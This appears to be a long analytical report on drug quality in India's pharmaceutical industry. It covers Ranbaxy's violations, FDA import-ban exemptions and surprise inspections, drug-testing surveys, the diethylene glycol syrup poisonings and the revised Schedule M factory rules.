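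Some of the evidence fits this picture. Thakur says a Ranbaxy official told him that the company took its greatest liberties where regulation was weakest and it was least likely to be caught, though the official disputes this. Still, the countries where Ranbaxy had invented all its data were mostly poor.

Ranbaxy fits this pattern less well, because it also deceived the FDA, whose penalties were the heaviest it faced. In December 2012, when the company was already under the consent decree, inspectors told managers at its Toansa plant that there were too many flies in the laboratory to count. Inspectors found the same problem in January 2014, although the company by then had strong financial reasons to fix it. Thakur's explanation was that a big firm cannot change its habits overnight. A state that starts applying penalties should therefore expect several years of failures from companies that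 developed without them.

The two kinds of plant also face different inspections. The FDA examines the factory and its records, whereas Indian regulators mostly test medicines taken from pharmacy shelves, according to Abrol and colleagues. A shelf test can catch a weak tablet, but it would not reveal that the maker had retested a bad batch until it passed.

### India's regulator responds

India's regulators took no comparable action against Ranbaxy. In *Dirty medicine*, an article in the magazine *Governance Now* with the same title as Eban's, Pankaj Kumar (2014) argues that they could have acted on the whistleblowers' complaints in 2004–05 or after the guilty plea in 2013.

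The government did react to the plea. A junior minister, Srikant Kumar Jena, told Parliament that the Drug Controller General had orders to review Ranbaxy's Indian factories and the quality of the drugs they made for Indian patients. The Drug Controller General heads the Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation (CDSCO), India's national drug regulator. In August 2013 a member of Parliament asked whether Ranbaxy was selling medicines in India that the FDA had banned. Jena did not answer the question. He replied, correctly, that Indian law, unlike US law, does not treat a drug as adulterated just because its maker broke manufacturing rules.

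The Drug Controller General, G. N. Singh, told the newspaper *Business Standard* that if he followed US standards he would "have to shut almost all drug facilities". He later said that countries set different standards according to their technology and economic situation, and that this did not make Indian medicines far inferior. He wanted long-term spending on regulators and testing laboratories.

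Singh was partly right. If he was right about the number of plants, closing them would have cut off medicines and jobs, and no official was likely to do it. His remark shows that the regulator thought the industry could not survive US-level enforcement, but it was about factories and is not evidence that most Indian medicines were bad. India had let thousands of small factories open before deciding what standard they must meet, and by 2014 their number had become an argument against raising it.

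The Indian health activist Mira Shiva thought there could be a conspiracy against Indian generic makers, because India was under attack over its patent laws. She found it hard to believe that a company under such scrutiny would let flies into its laboratory. But Ranbaxy had not denied the findings, and it apologised for the suspension of shipments.

### Banned factories that kept shipping

The FDA weakened its import bans by granting exemptions. In June 2025 the American investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that since 2013 the FDA had let more than 20 banned foreign factories, nearly all in India, keep shipping certain drugs to the United States. The exemptions covered at least 150 drugs or their ingredients.

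The exceptions were a response to shortages. Profit margins on old generics are thin and few companies make them. By 2010 more than 200 critical medicines were scarce in the United States, and FDA enforcement had made this worse by forcing some production lines to stop temporarily. Congress criticised the agency and in 2012 began requiring it to report each year on what it was doing about shortages. The FDA's shortage team gained a say whenever other officials wanted to ban a factory. If the team thought no other company could supply a drug, the FDA could exempt that drug from the ban.

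In 2022, for example, three inspectors arrived unannounced at Sun's plant in Halol, western India, and found what looked like metal shavings on the equipment, along with records of contaminated vials that had gone to the United States. The FDA banned imports from the plant but exempted more than a dozen of its drugs, including treatments for cancer and epilepsy.

In 2022, inspectors found that workers at a plant owned by another Indian company, Intas, had destroyed test records and poured acid on some of them. At a second Intas plant, they found that staff routinely manipulated records to hide particles in the drugs. Intas stopped production at the first plant after its inspection. That plant had been a major supplier of the chemotherapy drug cisplatin, and in 2023 American hospitals ran short of the drug. Both a bad factory and its closure could harm cancer patients. When the FDA banned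 imports from both plants later that year, it granted more than 50 exemptions.

Officials who defend the practice say the FDA required extra quality checks, sometimes by an independent laboratory, with outside consultants to verify the results. One former official called the odds of an unsafe or ineffective drug "tiny". Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre for most of this period, said the alternative might have been an unknown manufacturer, perhaps in China.

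Critics inside the agency answer that these checks depend on companies that the FDA banned partly because their test results were unreliable. The FDA did not routinely test the exempted drugs itself. ProPublica found more than 600 complaints about exempted drugs from the Sun and Intas plants, describing about 70 hospitalisations and nine deaths. These reports do not show that the drugs caused the harm, and the FDA had received similar complaints about some of the same medicines from other makers. But the agency did not look for patterns in the complaints, so it is not known whether the drugs hurt patients.

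Letting a banned plant supply a drug that patients cannot get elsewhere is reasonable, but doing so without telling patients, or without the independent tests that the European Union requires for drugs from India and China, is harder to defend. In 2008 the FDA publicly exempted one Ranbaxy antiviral because no other company supplied it to the United States. Later exemptions appeared in the agency's import alert lists, but it did not publicise them, and it first told Congress about them in a footnote in 2024, as ProPublica reported. Woodcock said the FDA believed the drugs were safe and saw no need to make the practice public.

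The FDA had helped create its own dependence on these factories. It granted Sun more than 250 generic approvals from the late 2000s onward, while inspectors were reporting problems at its plants. Woodcock said the agency feared lawsuits if it refused new drugs because of a company's past record, although no law stopped it from refusing. Peter Baker, a former FDA inspector, said of such companies: "They grew to be monsters and now we can't go back." This is Collingridge's problem of entrenchment on the buyer's side, because American patients had come to need the factories that their regulator wanted to punish.

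Bans still led many companies to make repairs. ProPublica found in August 2025 that most factories that had received exemptions were no longer banned, and the FDA lifts a ban only after the plant fixes its faults. Other companies did not improve. Wockhardt, which had exemptions in 2013, was still under a ban when it announced in July 2025 that it would stop making generics for the United States. In June 2025 inspectors returned to Sun's Halol plant, where they first reported serious faults 11 years earlier, and again found dirty equipment and impurities in injectable drugs. The FDA kept the ban, and the exempted drugs continued to arrive, according to ProPublica.

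### Inspections without warning

On 6 May 2025 the FDA announced that it would make more unannounced visits to foreign factories. Until then foreign plants had received up to 12 weeks' notice, according to the law firm Cooley's note *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025). The FDA described the change as an extension of a pilot programme in India and China.

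The FDA's India office carried out 139 inspections in fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025, and 47% of them were unannounced. Of its first 76 inspections in fiscal 2026, 87% were unannounced. The unannounced share in China rose from 19% to 61%.

Surprise inspections give manufacturers less time to forge records, but the FDA needs enough inspectors to carry them out. It made 621 foreign and 444 domestic drug inspections in fiscal 2023, according to GAO's *FDA Should Implement Strategies to Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024). In 2022, the GAO had asked the agency for a plan to keep enough inspectors for foreign sites.

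Surprise visits also don't stop the FDA from granting exemptions. Inspectors found metal shavings at Halol on an unannounced visit in 2022, but the plant kept shipping some of its drugs. The FDA also has little reason to visit the thousands of Indian factories that make nothing for the United States.

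## 2002–2025: One industry makes drugs to two levels of quality

The factories that the FDA inspects are often not the ones that supply Indian patients, even when the same company sells the drugs. Abrol and colleagues trace this division to India's 2002 drug policy. The 1978 policy had put the home market first, but officials designed the 2002 policy to increase exports to the United States and Europe. It offered tax breaks and looser licensing, let foreign investors own Indian drug companies outright, and rewarded Indian companies for investing abroad.

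Large firms kept their own plants for the American and European markets, where regulators inspect factories. They increasingly paid smaller firms to make the medicines they sold in India and in countries with weak regulators. Pfizer and Dr Reddy's Laboratories, for example, contracted out the manufacture of several generics whose buyers were sensitive to price.

Besides loan licences, Indian law allows contract manufacturing, in which a brand's owner pays another firm to make, test and pack the drug. The manufacturer is then responsible for good manufacturing practice. One factory can make drugs for several brands, so rival brands may come from the same production line, and a well-known brand name doesn't reliably show who made a medicine. The same factory can also follow strict practice for a European order and looser practice for an Indian one.

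A government survey in 2023 counted 7,673 drug factories. Micro, small and medium enterprises (MSMEs) ran about 88% of them, and 954 were large. Other counts are higher, such as the roughly 10,500 in Pulitzer Center's *The Massive Failures of India's Drug Regulatory System* (2025). In a 2017 WHO survey of 288 manufacturers, about 44% made only their own products, and the rest did contract work full-time or part-time. Only 120 of the 288 had their own testing laboratory. Contract makers complained of thin margins and late payment by large firms.

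In 2017 the government proposed abolishing loan licences, but industry associations resisted, warning of closures and shortages. A 2020 rule instead made the company that markets a drug responsible for its quality along with the manufacturer. Abrol and colleagues want the government to enforce this rule strictly, because that would give large firms a reason to check their contractors.

### What the cost figures show

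Abrol and colleagues also use company accounts to argue that firms cut spending on medicines for Indian patients. The home market's share of the industry's production costs fell from 70% in 1997–2006 to 39% in 2007–2016. The ratio of home-market production costs to sales fell from 0.416 to 0.235, while the ratio for exports rose from 0.170 to 0.278. They conclude that such cost-cutting is bound to affect quality.

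The ratios do not support that conclusion. The table's four ratios, for home sales, exported goods, exported services and processing work, add up to the ratio for the whole industry. This is only possible if each one divides its cost by the industry's total sales, so the home-market ratio compares the cost of medicines sold in India with the whole industry's sales.

For example, an invented company sells 60 rupees of medicine in India and 40 abroad, and spends 36 rupees making the Indian medicine, so its ratio is 36 divided by 100, or 0.36. Ten years later its exports have grown to 140 rupees, while its Indian sales and costs are the same. The ratio has halved to 36 divided by 200, or 0.18, although the company spends as much on each Indian tablet as before.

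Similarly, in the real figures, spending on production for the home market rose about 2.4 times in rupees between the two decades, while spending on exported goods rose almost sevenfold. The figures do not appear to allow for inflation, and they do not show how many medicines the money produced. They show that exports became the larger part of the business, but not that companies spent less on each Indian tablet. They also do not show that the change began with the 2002 policy, because the first decade includes years before and after it, and the export share of output had already doubled in the 1990s.

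### Indian antibiotics in African pharmacies

Tests of the medicines themselves provide better evidence of two levels of quality. *Poor Quality Drugs and Global Trade*, by Bate, Jin and colleagues, reports tests of drugs from pharmacies in 22 cities across 18 low- and middle-income countries. Between 2009 and 2012, local shoppers told pharmacists that a relative needed a particular drug and bought whichever brand the pharmacist suggested. Of the treatments they bought, 1,470 were labelled as made in India, including two common antibiotics and two tuberculosis drugs.

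The researchers used thin-layer chromatography, a cheap method in which a solvent carries a dissolved sample along a coated plate, where it forms a spot. The distance the spot travels identifies the ingredient, and the spot's intensity indicates the amount. A sample passed if it contained at least 80% of the correct amount of active ingredient. The researchers called it substandard if it contained some but less than that, and falsified if it contained none.

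| Where shoppers bought the drug | Samples | Passed | Substandard | Falsified | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 956 | 91.0% | 5.6% | 3.3% | $1.40 |
| Africa | 430 | 83.7% | 11.4% | 4.9% | $4.62 |
| Brazil, China, Russia, Thailand and Turkey | 84 | 95.2% | 0% | 4.8% | $11.23 |

Bate and colleagues compared the same drug under the same company's label in different places, and the African samples were still worse. The difference therefore did not arise simply because African countries bought from worse Indian companies. Almost all of it came from drugs that the destination country had not registered. Registered drugs passed at similar rates everywhere, between 91.9% and 94.4%, but fewer than half of the unregistered drugs bought in Africa passed.

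Poor storage could also weaken a drug, but the Indian cities in the study were hotter than the African ones. Counterfeiters could have copied Indian labels, and the companies confirmed that eight samples were fakes from China. But all eight contained no active ingredient, and a counterfeiter saves most by leaving it out. The researchers therefore thought the underdosed tablets more likely came from real Indian manufacturers, or that export traders chose worse batches for Africa. They based this on economic reasoning and did not trace any tablet back to a factory.

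When the working paper appeared in 2014, the India Brand Equity Foundation, which promotes Indian exports for the government, called it part of a "smear campaign", according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *India accuses American Enterprise Institute researchers of "smear campaign"* (2014). D. G. Shah of the Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance, which represents large drug makers, objected that Roger Bate's team blamed manufacturers and the Indian regulator even though they admitted in the paper that storage and counterfeiting might play a part. Bate replied that his team had never targeted India and had listed these other causes in the paper.

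Shah was right that the study cannot identify who was at fault, but this does not explain why the African samples were worse. A more serious limit is that the test checked only for the active ingredient, not for impurities or tablets that fail to dissolve, so it probably missed some bad drugs in every country. The five middle-income countries contributed only 84 samples, all of one antibiotic, so their result is less certain.

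Indian companies could evidently make good medicines cheaply, and some of their drugs did well wherever people bought them. The study included 80 samples of drugs that WHO had checked and approved for international purchase. Of these, 79 passed, and the other was probably a counterfeit. In earlier tests, described in Fierce Pharma's *Africa tops China for drug variability*, Bate found little variation in the products of big Indian companies and more in those of small ones.

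### What India's own survey found

India's government commissioned a much larger test, partly to answer such criticism. Tandon reported in the *Tribune* that Singh, the Drug Controller General, said misleading reports harmed exports and officials wanted to reassure themselves and the world. The results are in the Ministry of Health & Family Welfare's *National Drug Survey 2014-16*.

Inspectors chose shops and government stores at random and took up to six different medicines from each. Ten government laboratories then tested 47,012 samples, including some from ports. They found that 3% of samples from retail shops were not of standard quality, compared with 10.02% of those from government hospitals, dispensaries and stores. Fakes were rare, at 0.023% of retail samples and 0.059% of government samples. The most common reasons for failure were the wrong amount of active ingredient and tablets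 that did not dissolve properly.

The failure rate of government medicine also varied by where patients got it. It was 4.11% in dispensaries of the health scheme for central government employees and 11.03% in the stores of civil hospitals, which many poorer patients use.

The survey covered a wider range of drugs than Bate's team and used many more tests. Its random selection also makes it a better guide to Indian medicine as a whole. Still, the 3% figure has limits:

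- Officials drew shops from lists of registered outlets, so unlicensed sellers were left out.
- A medicine counted only if the shop had enough stock for every test, which meant about 70 tablets. This probably favoured busier shops.
- The Ministry of Health & Family Welfare gave equal importance to 224 drugs, so a rarely used cancer drug mattered as much as paracetamol. The 3% is a share of products on sale, and the share of tablets that patients swallow could be higher or lower.
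- Government inspectors collected the samples and government laboratories tested them, although the government had a stake in the result.

Some critics doubt India's drug-testing methods in general. In Citizens for Affordable, Safe & Effective Medicine's *Petition to setup Expert Committee to examine the sampling and testing protocols* (2020), the Ranbaxy whistleblower Dinesh Thakur asked the health minister to review routine testing. He wrote that inspectors have little guidance on which drugs to pick, that laboratories test a single sample from a batch, and that they look for impurities other than bacteria only when the official standards require it. For some drug combinations with no official standard, the laboratory has to use a test that the manufacturer supplies. Thakur also wanted officials to check the factory's batch records.

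These complaints apply less to the national survey, which sampled drugs at random and did find some with excess impurities. But like other shelf tests, it could not detect faked factory records.

Later figures are similar. In the year to March 2025, regulators tested about 116,000 samples and found 3,104 substandard, or 2.7%, according to India Med Today's *Over 3,000 Drug Samples Declared Not of Standard Quality in 2024–25*. Because inspectors choose these samples themselves, the figure does not show whether quality has improved since the survey.

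Scroll describes a more recent private test in which all 131 generics passed, including some from government pharmacies, but finds the result hard to believe given the survey. If 3% of generics were bad, a random sample of 131 would all pass only about one time in fifty. The tested drugs may have been better than average, the tests may have been less demanding, or quality may have improved.

### Old generics in the United States

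The third major study concerns the strictly regulated half of the industry. *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?* (2025), by In Joon Noh, John Gray, George Ball and two colleagues, compared Indian-made and American-made generics sold in the United States. The FDA does not publish where a drug is made, so the researchers worked it out from drug labels. They matched 2,443 drugs by active ingredient, form and route into the body, then counted reports to the FDA of serious harm (hospitalisation, disability or death). The study covered 2009 to 2018, according to Bloomberg Law's *India Pharma Group Blasts Study Linking Drugs to Safety Risk* (2025).

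After the researchers adjusted for differences such as the volume sold, the Indian drugs had 54% more such reports, according to the Kelley School of Business, where Ball teaches. *Study finds significantly higher adverse events in generic drugs imported from India* (Thomas, 2025) quotes the paper as saying that generics that had been on the market for years accounted for the whole difference. Gray said that as a drug ages, its price falls and competition to cut costs grows, which may lead firms to compromise on quality.

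The Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance rejected the study. According to ThePrint's *Top pharma alliance refutes 'ill-researched' US study linking Indian generics* (2025), its main objections were that reports of side effects do not prove that a drug caused them, that several people may report the same case, and that companies must file reports under a drug's approval number, whichever factory made it. The researchers used approval numbers to connect reports with factories, so if one approval covers several plants, they may have linked some reports to the wrong factory.

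Ball (2025), in *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging*, replied that flaws in the database should affect Indian and American drugs alike, and that random errors would not produce so strong a difference. This reply assumes that reporting is equally complete for both countries' drugs. Thakur told ThePrint that manufacturers file a large portion of the reports. If Indian companies report more diligently than American ones, the data overstate the difference between their drugs, and if they report less diligently, the data understate it.

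But differences in reporting habits would probably produce a gap for new drugs too, and the researchers found one only for old drugs. The study is therefore good evidence of a problem with older Indian generics, though the 54% figure is not a reliable measure of its size. The study compares American-made drugs with Indian drugs made for the American market, so it cannot show whether Indian patients get worse medicines than American patients do.

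The alliance also pointed out that the share of FDA inspections of Indian companies that ended in the worst rating fell from 23% in 2014 to 11% in 2024, below the global rate of 14%. Some of that improvement may reflect advance notice of inspections. Ball and colleagues studied Indian plants that the FDA inspected with notice and later without it, and found that the odds of the worst rating were nearly 250% higher when inspectors came unannounced. A plant with a 10% chance of the worst rating with notice would have about a 28% chance without it.

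### Three explanations of poor quality

Weak enforcement is the simplest explanation. The 2003 Mashelkar committee recommended one inspector for every 50 factories and one for every 200 sellers, and a parliamentary committee repeated the advice in 2013. India needed about 3,200 inspectors to meet this standard but had 1,467 in September 2015, according to the Pulitzer Center. National officials carried out 10,159 inspections between April 2015 and January 2019. They began 142 prosecutions and finished eight.

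States also have reasons to be lenient. A company refused a licence in one state can set up in another. An inspector cannot enter a factory in another state without a local inspector, and states that want to attract drug companies have little reason to provide one. If enforcement matters most, drugs from the same company should be better where regulators are stricter. Bate's team found roughly this, but the countries in their study with weak regulators also tended to be poor. When the researchers accounted for income and other national differences, the gap between Africa and India was no longer statistically significant. The FDA's surprise inspections are a better test because they changed the oversight of the same plants. Strict inspection found more faults, but it will take years of drug testing to learn whether it also makes medicines better.

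Buyers who insist on low prices may also push manufacturers to save on quality. The failures in India's government supply fit this explanation, because shops and public hospitals in the same state buy from factories regulated under the same law. In Jammu and Kashmir, where 17 of 203 samples from government hospitals failed, Lateef reported that buyers overlooked quality to get low prices. But the survey's recommendations mention both poor storage in government warehouses and weak selection of suppliers, so price may explain only part of the difference between shops and hospitals. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism says that government price caps on essential drugs increase the pressure on manufacturers to save on quality.

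Indian makers reply that low cost is not a sign of low quality. In a statement printed in Deccan Herald, the Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance credited its members' low prices to cheaper labour, automation and large factories. These are real advantages, and Indian patients paid much less than African patients for better medicines. But the extra money African patients paid may not have reached the manufacturers. A good test of whether low prices reduce quality would compare the failure rates of the same drugs before and after the government capped their prices, with similar uncapped drugs as a control.

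Companies probably cut corners because price competition pushes them to save money and weak inspection makes them less likely to be caught. Old generics are cheap whether they are made in India or the United States, but during the period that Noh and colleagues studied, American plants faced surprise inspections and most Indian plants did not. An American company that skipped tests to save money was therefore more likely to be caught.

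The third explanation, from Abrol and colleagues, is that the 2002 policy left production for Indian patients to contractors whose margins were too thin to pay for proper testing. India's dependence on Chinese ingredients grew at the same time. China supplied more than 57% of India's imported bulk drugs and intermediates from 2013–14 onwards and over 74% by 2024–25.

The policy probably made the split worse but cannot have created it, because loan licences and poor-quality medicines were already common. To show that the policy caused poor quality, researchers would need to have comparable tests from before 2002 and to compare drugs that a company made in its own plants with drugs it bought from contractors. None of the three studies did this. The national survey found failures among well-known companies as well as obscure ones. Hargreaves lists nine failed samples from Dr Reddy's and seven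 from Cipla, against 61 from the much less famous Unicure. These counts do not show how many of each company's samples passed, or whether a contractor made the ones that failed.

### How far permissive rules were a cause

India was permissive about patents, licensing and enforcement. The patent law did not lower quality by itself. Loose licensing did more harm because it gave companies many cheap contractors to choose from. Weak enforcement is the most plausible cause of poor quality, because price pressure and contracting would have done less damage if contractors who skipped tests had expected to lose their licences.

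The national survey partly supports this. The 1,850 failed samples came from 569 of the 1,719 factories in the survey, and 22 factories accounted for a third of the failures. Most factories worked under the same weak rules, and about two-thirds had no failed samples. Factories could therefore make good medicine under weak rules, but those rules allowed the worst factories to stay open.

Some of the 22 may have been large plants that supplied many samples, and closing them could have caused shortages. Even so, regulators could have started with them. The survey's results would have let regulators go after a large share of the bad medicines by inspecting a few dozen plants, without closing almost every factory, which Singh had feared would be necessary.

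## 2022–2026: Poisoned syrups push India to tighten its factory rules

Since 2022, deaths from poisoned syrup have done more than any survey to change India's drug rules. Poisoned syrup kills children in clusters, whereas weak tablets rarely cause a scandal because a patient who stays ill seldom learns why. The poison is usually diethylene glycol, an industrial solvent used in brake fluid and coolants. It causes kidney failure, and children are usually the first to die because their kidneys are smaller. The danger was already known when India's drug industry took off, since the solvent had killed more than 100 people in the United States in 1937.

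### How the solvent gets into a syrup

Factories make syrup by dissolving a medicine in a thick liquid such as propylene glycol or glycerine. Diethylene glycol is also thick, clear, sweetish and almost odourless, according to the review *Diethylene glycol poisoning* (2009), so workers cannot tell it from the proper ingredient by looking at it. In the view of Science Chronicle (2025), contaminated propylene glycol very likely caused the deaths in central India in 2025.

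The poison can get into syrup by accident or by fraud. Abrol and colleagues explain that some ways of making glycerine leave behind diethylene glycol and a related poison, ethylene glycol. Both chemicals are much cheaper than medical-grade solvents, which tempts suppliers and drug makers to substitute them. *Over 300 children dead in 3 years* (2025), an article in the Hindu-nationalist weekly *Organiser*, blames manufacturers who want to cut costs, but a dishonest supplier can also deceive a manufacturer. Either way, the drug maker should catch the poison, because Indian law requires it to test solvents before using them.

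Only a test for the solvent itself will detect it. A laboratory that measured just the active ingredient, as Roger Bate's team did in its pharmacy study, could pass a poisoned syrup. The reliable method is gas chromatography, in which a stream of gas carries a vaporised sample through a long, narrow tube. Chemicals come out at different times, so diethylene glycol can be detected even when mixed with glycerine.

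Simpler tests can miss the contamination. Abrol and colleagues describe a small company, Neurochem, whose glycerine only just passed the required test. The company asked a government institute in Lucknow to check further. The sample also passed for purity there, but it absorbed infrared light unlike pure glycerine. Gas chromatography and mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass, then found significant amounts of both poisons. Other small firms heard about the result by word of mouth, and Abrol and colleagues credit this with averting deaths. A company that ran only the required test, and ran it correctly, could still have poisoned its customers.

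With the right equipment, a solvent is easier to check than a batch of tablets. A sample of tablets can miss a few bad ones among thousands, but a liquid is much the same throughout a drum, so testing one sample can protect every bottle filled from that drum. Contaminated solvent should therefore be among the easiest quality failures to prevent in India's drug industry.

### Poisonings since 1972

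The table draws on Organiser and on lists by Bajeli-Datt, a reporter at the *New Indian Express*, and BOOM, a fact-checking site. The table gives a range where reports disagree.

| Year | Place | Reported deaths | Product or maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 or 1973 | Chennai | 14–15 | |
| 1986 | Mumbai | 14 | Glycerine in a hospital |
| 1988 | Bihar | 11 | |
| 1998 | Gurgaon, near Delhi | 33 | Cough syrup |
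| 2019–20 | Jammu | at least 12 | Coldbest-PC, from Digital Vision |
| 2022 | The Gambia | about 70 | Syrups from Maiden Pharmaceuticals |
| 2022 | Uzbekistan | 18–20 | Dok-1 Max, from Marion Biotech |
| 2023 | Cameroon | 6–12 | Naturcold, traced to Riemann Labs |
| 2025 | Madhya Pradesh | 25–26 | Coldrif, from Sresan |

That comes to about 110 deaths in India and about 100 abroad. The true number is probably higher, because these lists include only clusters that doctors recognised. In 1998, for example, Delhi hospitals also admitted 150 children with acute kidney failure.

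The 1986 deaths led to the most thorough inquiry. Patients at Mumbai's J. J. Hospital had received glycerine that was 18.5% diethylene glycol, according to The Quint's *Explained*. A commission under Justice Lentin examined the state's drug regulator. People's Democracy (2025), a communist party weekly, reports that the commission found deep corruption, interference by ministers and fabricated reports. The state suspended officials, but the weekly reports that no significant reform followed. The weekly is partisan, but investigators again found weak monitoring and too little testing when children died in Gurgaon 12 years later, which supports its account.

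After the Jammu deaths, Himachal Pradesh, the state where the syrup's maker had its factory, suspended the company's licence. India's government had already drafted stricter factory rules, but it did not adopt them until Indian syrups had killed children in other countries.

### The Gambia and Uzbekistan

Maiden Pharmaceuticals, in the northern state of Haryana, made the syrups linked to the Gambian deaths. WHO found unacceptable levels of diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol in them and in the syrup sold in Uzbekistan. In Cameroon, the bottle's label named an English company, but investigators traced the syrup to India.

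Maiden denies responsibility. By March 2025, India's inquiry was still incomplete and the authorities had taken no legal action against Maiden's executives over the deaths, according to the Pulitzer Center. Investigators were looking into whether Haryana's drug controller took a bribe of 50 million rupees (about $600,000) to help swap the test samples, an allegation he and the company dispute. A court convicted Maiden's founder in 2023 of exporting substandard drugs to Vietnam, ten years after the offence, and the company had kept exporting in the meantime. A former lawyer for Cipla, who had seen a photograph of Maiden's factory, described it as "between a cow-shed and an industrial warehouse" and asked how the state could have renewed its licences.

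*Killer cough syrups, zero accountability* (Goyal and Raju, 2026) describes a similar pattern of delay and legal loopholes at three drug companies. Abrol and colleagues attribute the leniency largely to weak regulators in the importing countries. American regulators could block Ranbaxy's drugs at the border and prosecutors could fine the company, but poorer countries had to rely more on India to punish its own exporters.

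Over a year, Indian officials cancelled or suspended the licences of more than 100 drug companies. The government also required a government laboratory to test every cough syrup before export. It did not require this test for syrup sold in India, which left Indian children without the same protection. A retired drug commissioner called such crackdowns "useless" because they briefly did what regulators should do all the time.

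### Coldrif

In the autumn of 2025, children in Chhindwara, a district of Madhya Pradesh in central India, began vomiting and running fevers, and stopped urinating. They had taken Coldrif, a cough syrup made by Sresan, a company in the southern state of Tamil Nadu.

The Union health ministry announced that the syrup samples contained no toxic contaminants, but Tamil Nadu's drug department found diethylene glycol in its own tests. Both results could be correct, because only certain batches contained the poison and a clean result applies only to the bottles tested. The ministry's announcement could have reassured parents who had a contaminated bottle at home. Punjab and some other states banned the contaminated batch.

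Abrol and colleagues take Tamil Nadu's speed as evidence that state regulators can work well. But the state was also responsible for overseeing Sresan, so its record is mixed. When inspectors visited the factory after the deaths, they recorded more than 300 faults, according to KNN India, a news service for small businesses. A factory is unlikely to develop so many faults within a few weeks, so earlier inspections had probably either missed them or led to no effective action.

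Nagarajan (2025) concludes in *DEG deaths* that the Coldrif tragedy showed the government's promises to be hollow. After the poisonings of 2020, 2022 and 2023, it had promised higher standards, regular inspections and firm action. Prasanna and Priya (2025), in *Let Me Explain*, also treat Coldrif as part of a pattern that goes back to Chennai in 1972.

The police have moved faster than they did over Maiden. They arrested Sresan's owner, G. Ranganathan, and Praveen Soni, a paediatrician whom they accuse of continuing to prescribe the syrup. In November 2026 the Supreme Court refused Soni bail, calling the case too serious (Hindustan Times, *SC rejects bail plea of doctor accused of prescribing cough syrup*, 2026). The Madhya Pradesh High Court refused Ranganathan bail around the start of December, according to a Hindi-language news report by Kumar (2026). Two of the company's sales representatives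 had won conditional bail in June, when their lawyer said he expected the trial to take time (The Pioneer, *HC grants bail to two in MP toxic cough syrup case*, 2026).

### Why earlier reform stalled

State governments license nearly all of India's drug factories. CDSCO, the national regulator, controls imports and new drugs. Once a new drug has been on the Indian market for four years, states can license other companies to make it without asking for the full test data that CDSCO requires. India only began requiring generic companies to prove bioequivalence in 2017, and it still exempts some categories.

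CDSCO can inspect a factory but generally cannot close it. A junior health minister told Parliament that CDSCO's regional offices send their findings and recommendations to the state, which decides whether to stop production, suspend the licence or prosecute (Bajeli-Datt 2026, *'Erring pharma companies': Over 1000 cough syrup manufacturers undergo intense audits*).

CDSCO is also short of staff. In December 2023 it had filled only 201 of its 504 inspector posts. In November 2024, with posts still vacant, it announced 250 more positions. Laboratories were underused too. Uttarakhand, a northern state with many drug factories, could test 750 samples a year but tested only 226 between April 2015 and January 2019. States seldom punished the breaches they found. Telangana found 3,853 firms violating their licences and prosecuted none.

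Official committees had identified these problems long before. The Mashelkar committee of 2003 asked for more inspectors and a strong national authority to take over factory licensing. In 2007 and 2013 the government introduced bills to create such an authority, but Parliament passed neither, and the government withdrew the second in 2016. India has also been considering a law on compulsory recalls of bad drugs since 1976 but has not passed one.

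In 2012 a parliamentary committee concluded that CDSCO had for decades put the drug industry's interests ahead of patients', and found that it had approved 31 new drugs in under three years without trials on Indian patients. This weakens the case that centralising regulation would fix the problem. A national authority would stop companies from moving to a more lenient state, but it might inherit CDSCO's vacancies and its closeness to industry. Abrol and colleagues oppose giving factory licensing to the centre, and point out that the large drug companies are the ones promoting it.

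Drug companies could resist reform through lobbying and political donations. In 2023 Laghu Udyog Bharati, an association of small firms with ties to the ruling party's parent organisation, wrote to the government asking it to stop drug inspections, which it called a "death sentence" for small manufacturers. It later retracted the letter. Records of anonymous political donations, disclosed in 2024 on the Supreme Court's orders, showed that 35 drug companies had given about $112 million. At least 22 of them had given to parties governing states where they had factories, and seven were under investigation for substandard drugs at the time. The donations gave state governments another reason to go easy on the factories they licensed, though the records do not prove that companies bought leniency.

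### What the revised Schedule M requires

Schedule M, the part of India's drug rules that sets good manufacturing practice, was already compulsory for drug manufacturers, and states were responsible for licensing them, the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare told Parliament. But enforcement was poor. After the foreign deaths, regulators inspected 162 factories and 14 public testing laboratories and found missing records, unproven processes, badly designed buildings and no investigation of failed batches, according to an official statement in India Seatrade News.

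The government then issued a stricter version, which brings Indian rules closer to WHO's. Under it, a manufacturer must:

- run a quality system that covers suppliers, distributors and any work it contracts out;
- choose and monitor its suppliers, and verify that each delivery is the right material from an approved source;
- investigate defects, review its quality regularly and report serious problems to the authorities;
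- put its agreements with contractors in writing and show the licensing authority how it passed on the manufacturing method.

The rule on deliveries bears most directly on poisoned syrup. A factory that followed it would know who sold it each drum of solvent and would check the contents. The rules on contracting out address the split in India's industry, since a large company that sells another firm's tablets under its own brand must now oversee how that firm makes them.

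The new rules depend on inspectors reading the records. The old rules also required solvent testing, but the syrup makers could ignore them because nobody checked.

### Deadlines and extensions

In 2023 the health minister, Mansukh Mandaviya, gave companies with yearly sales above 2.5 billion rupees (about $30 million) six months to comply with tighter factory rules and smaller ones 12 months, according to Oneindia's *Adopt WHO-Standard Manufacturing Practices*. The draft rules he approved dated from 2018.

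The government issued the final rules around the start of 2024 and gave smaller firms until December 2024 to comply. It then extended their deadline to 31 December 2025. According to Business Standard, a firm qualified for the extension only if, by May 2025, it had compared its factory with the new rules and filed a plan for closing the gaps.

The children poisoned by Coldrif died during this extra year. Smaller firms, probably including Sresan, were then exempt from the revised rules. Keeping the original deadline might have saved the children, but only if someone had inspected the factory, because Sresan was already breaking the older rules.

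Most small firms did not file a plan. India had about 8,500 small and medium drug factories, and around 2,000 of them already held a certificate that they met WHO's standard. Only about 1,700 of the other 6,500 filed, leaving about 4,800 that did not. The widely quoted estimate that nearly 5,000 factories could close probably comes from this number. Outlook Business' *Over 60% of Small Pharma Units May Face Closure* uses a similar figure. If the estimate does come from there, it counts factories that did not file a plan. Some of them may be close to compliance, and some that did file may be far from it.

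Filing also varied widely between states. Gujarat reported plans from 639 of 647 factories, but Himachal Pradesh reported about 116 from more than 650, according to Laafon, a vendor whose website tracks the rules. The two states' factories are unlikely to differ that much, so the gap is probably due partly to how hard each state's officials pressed them to file.

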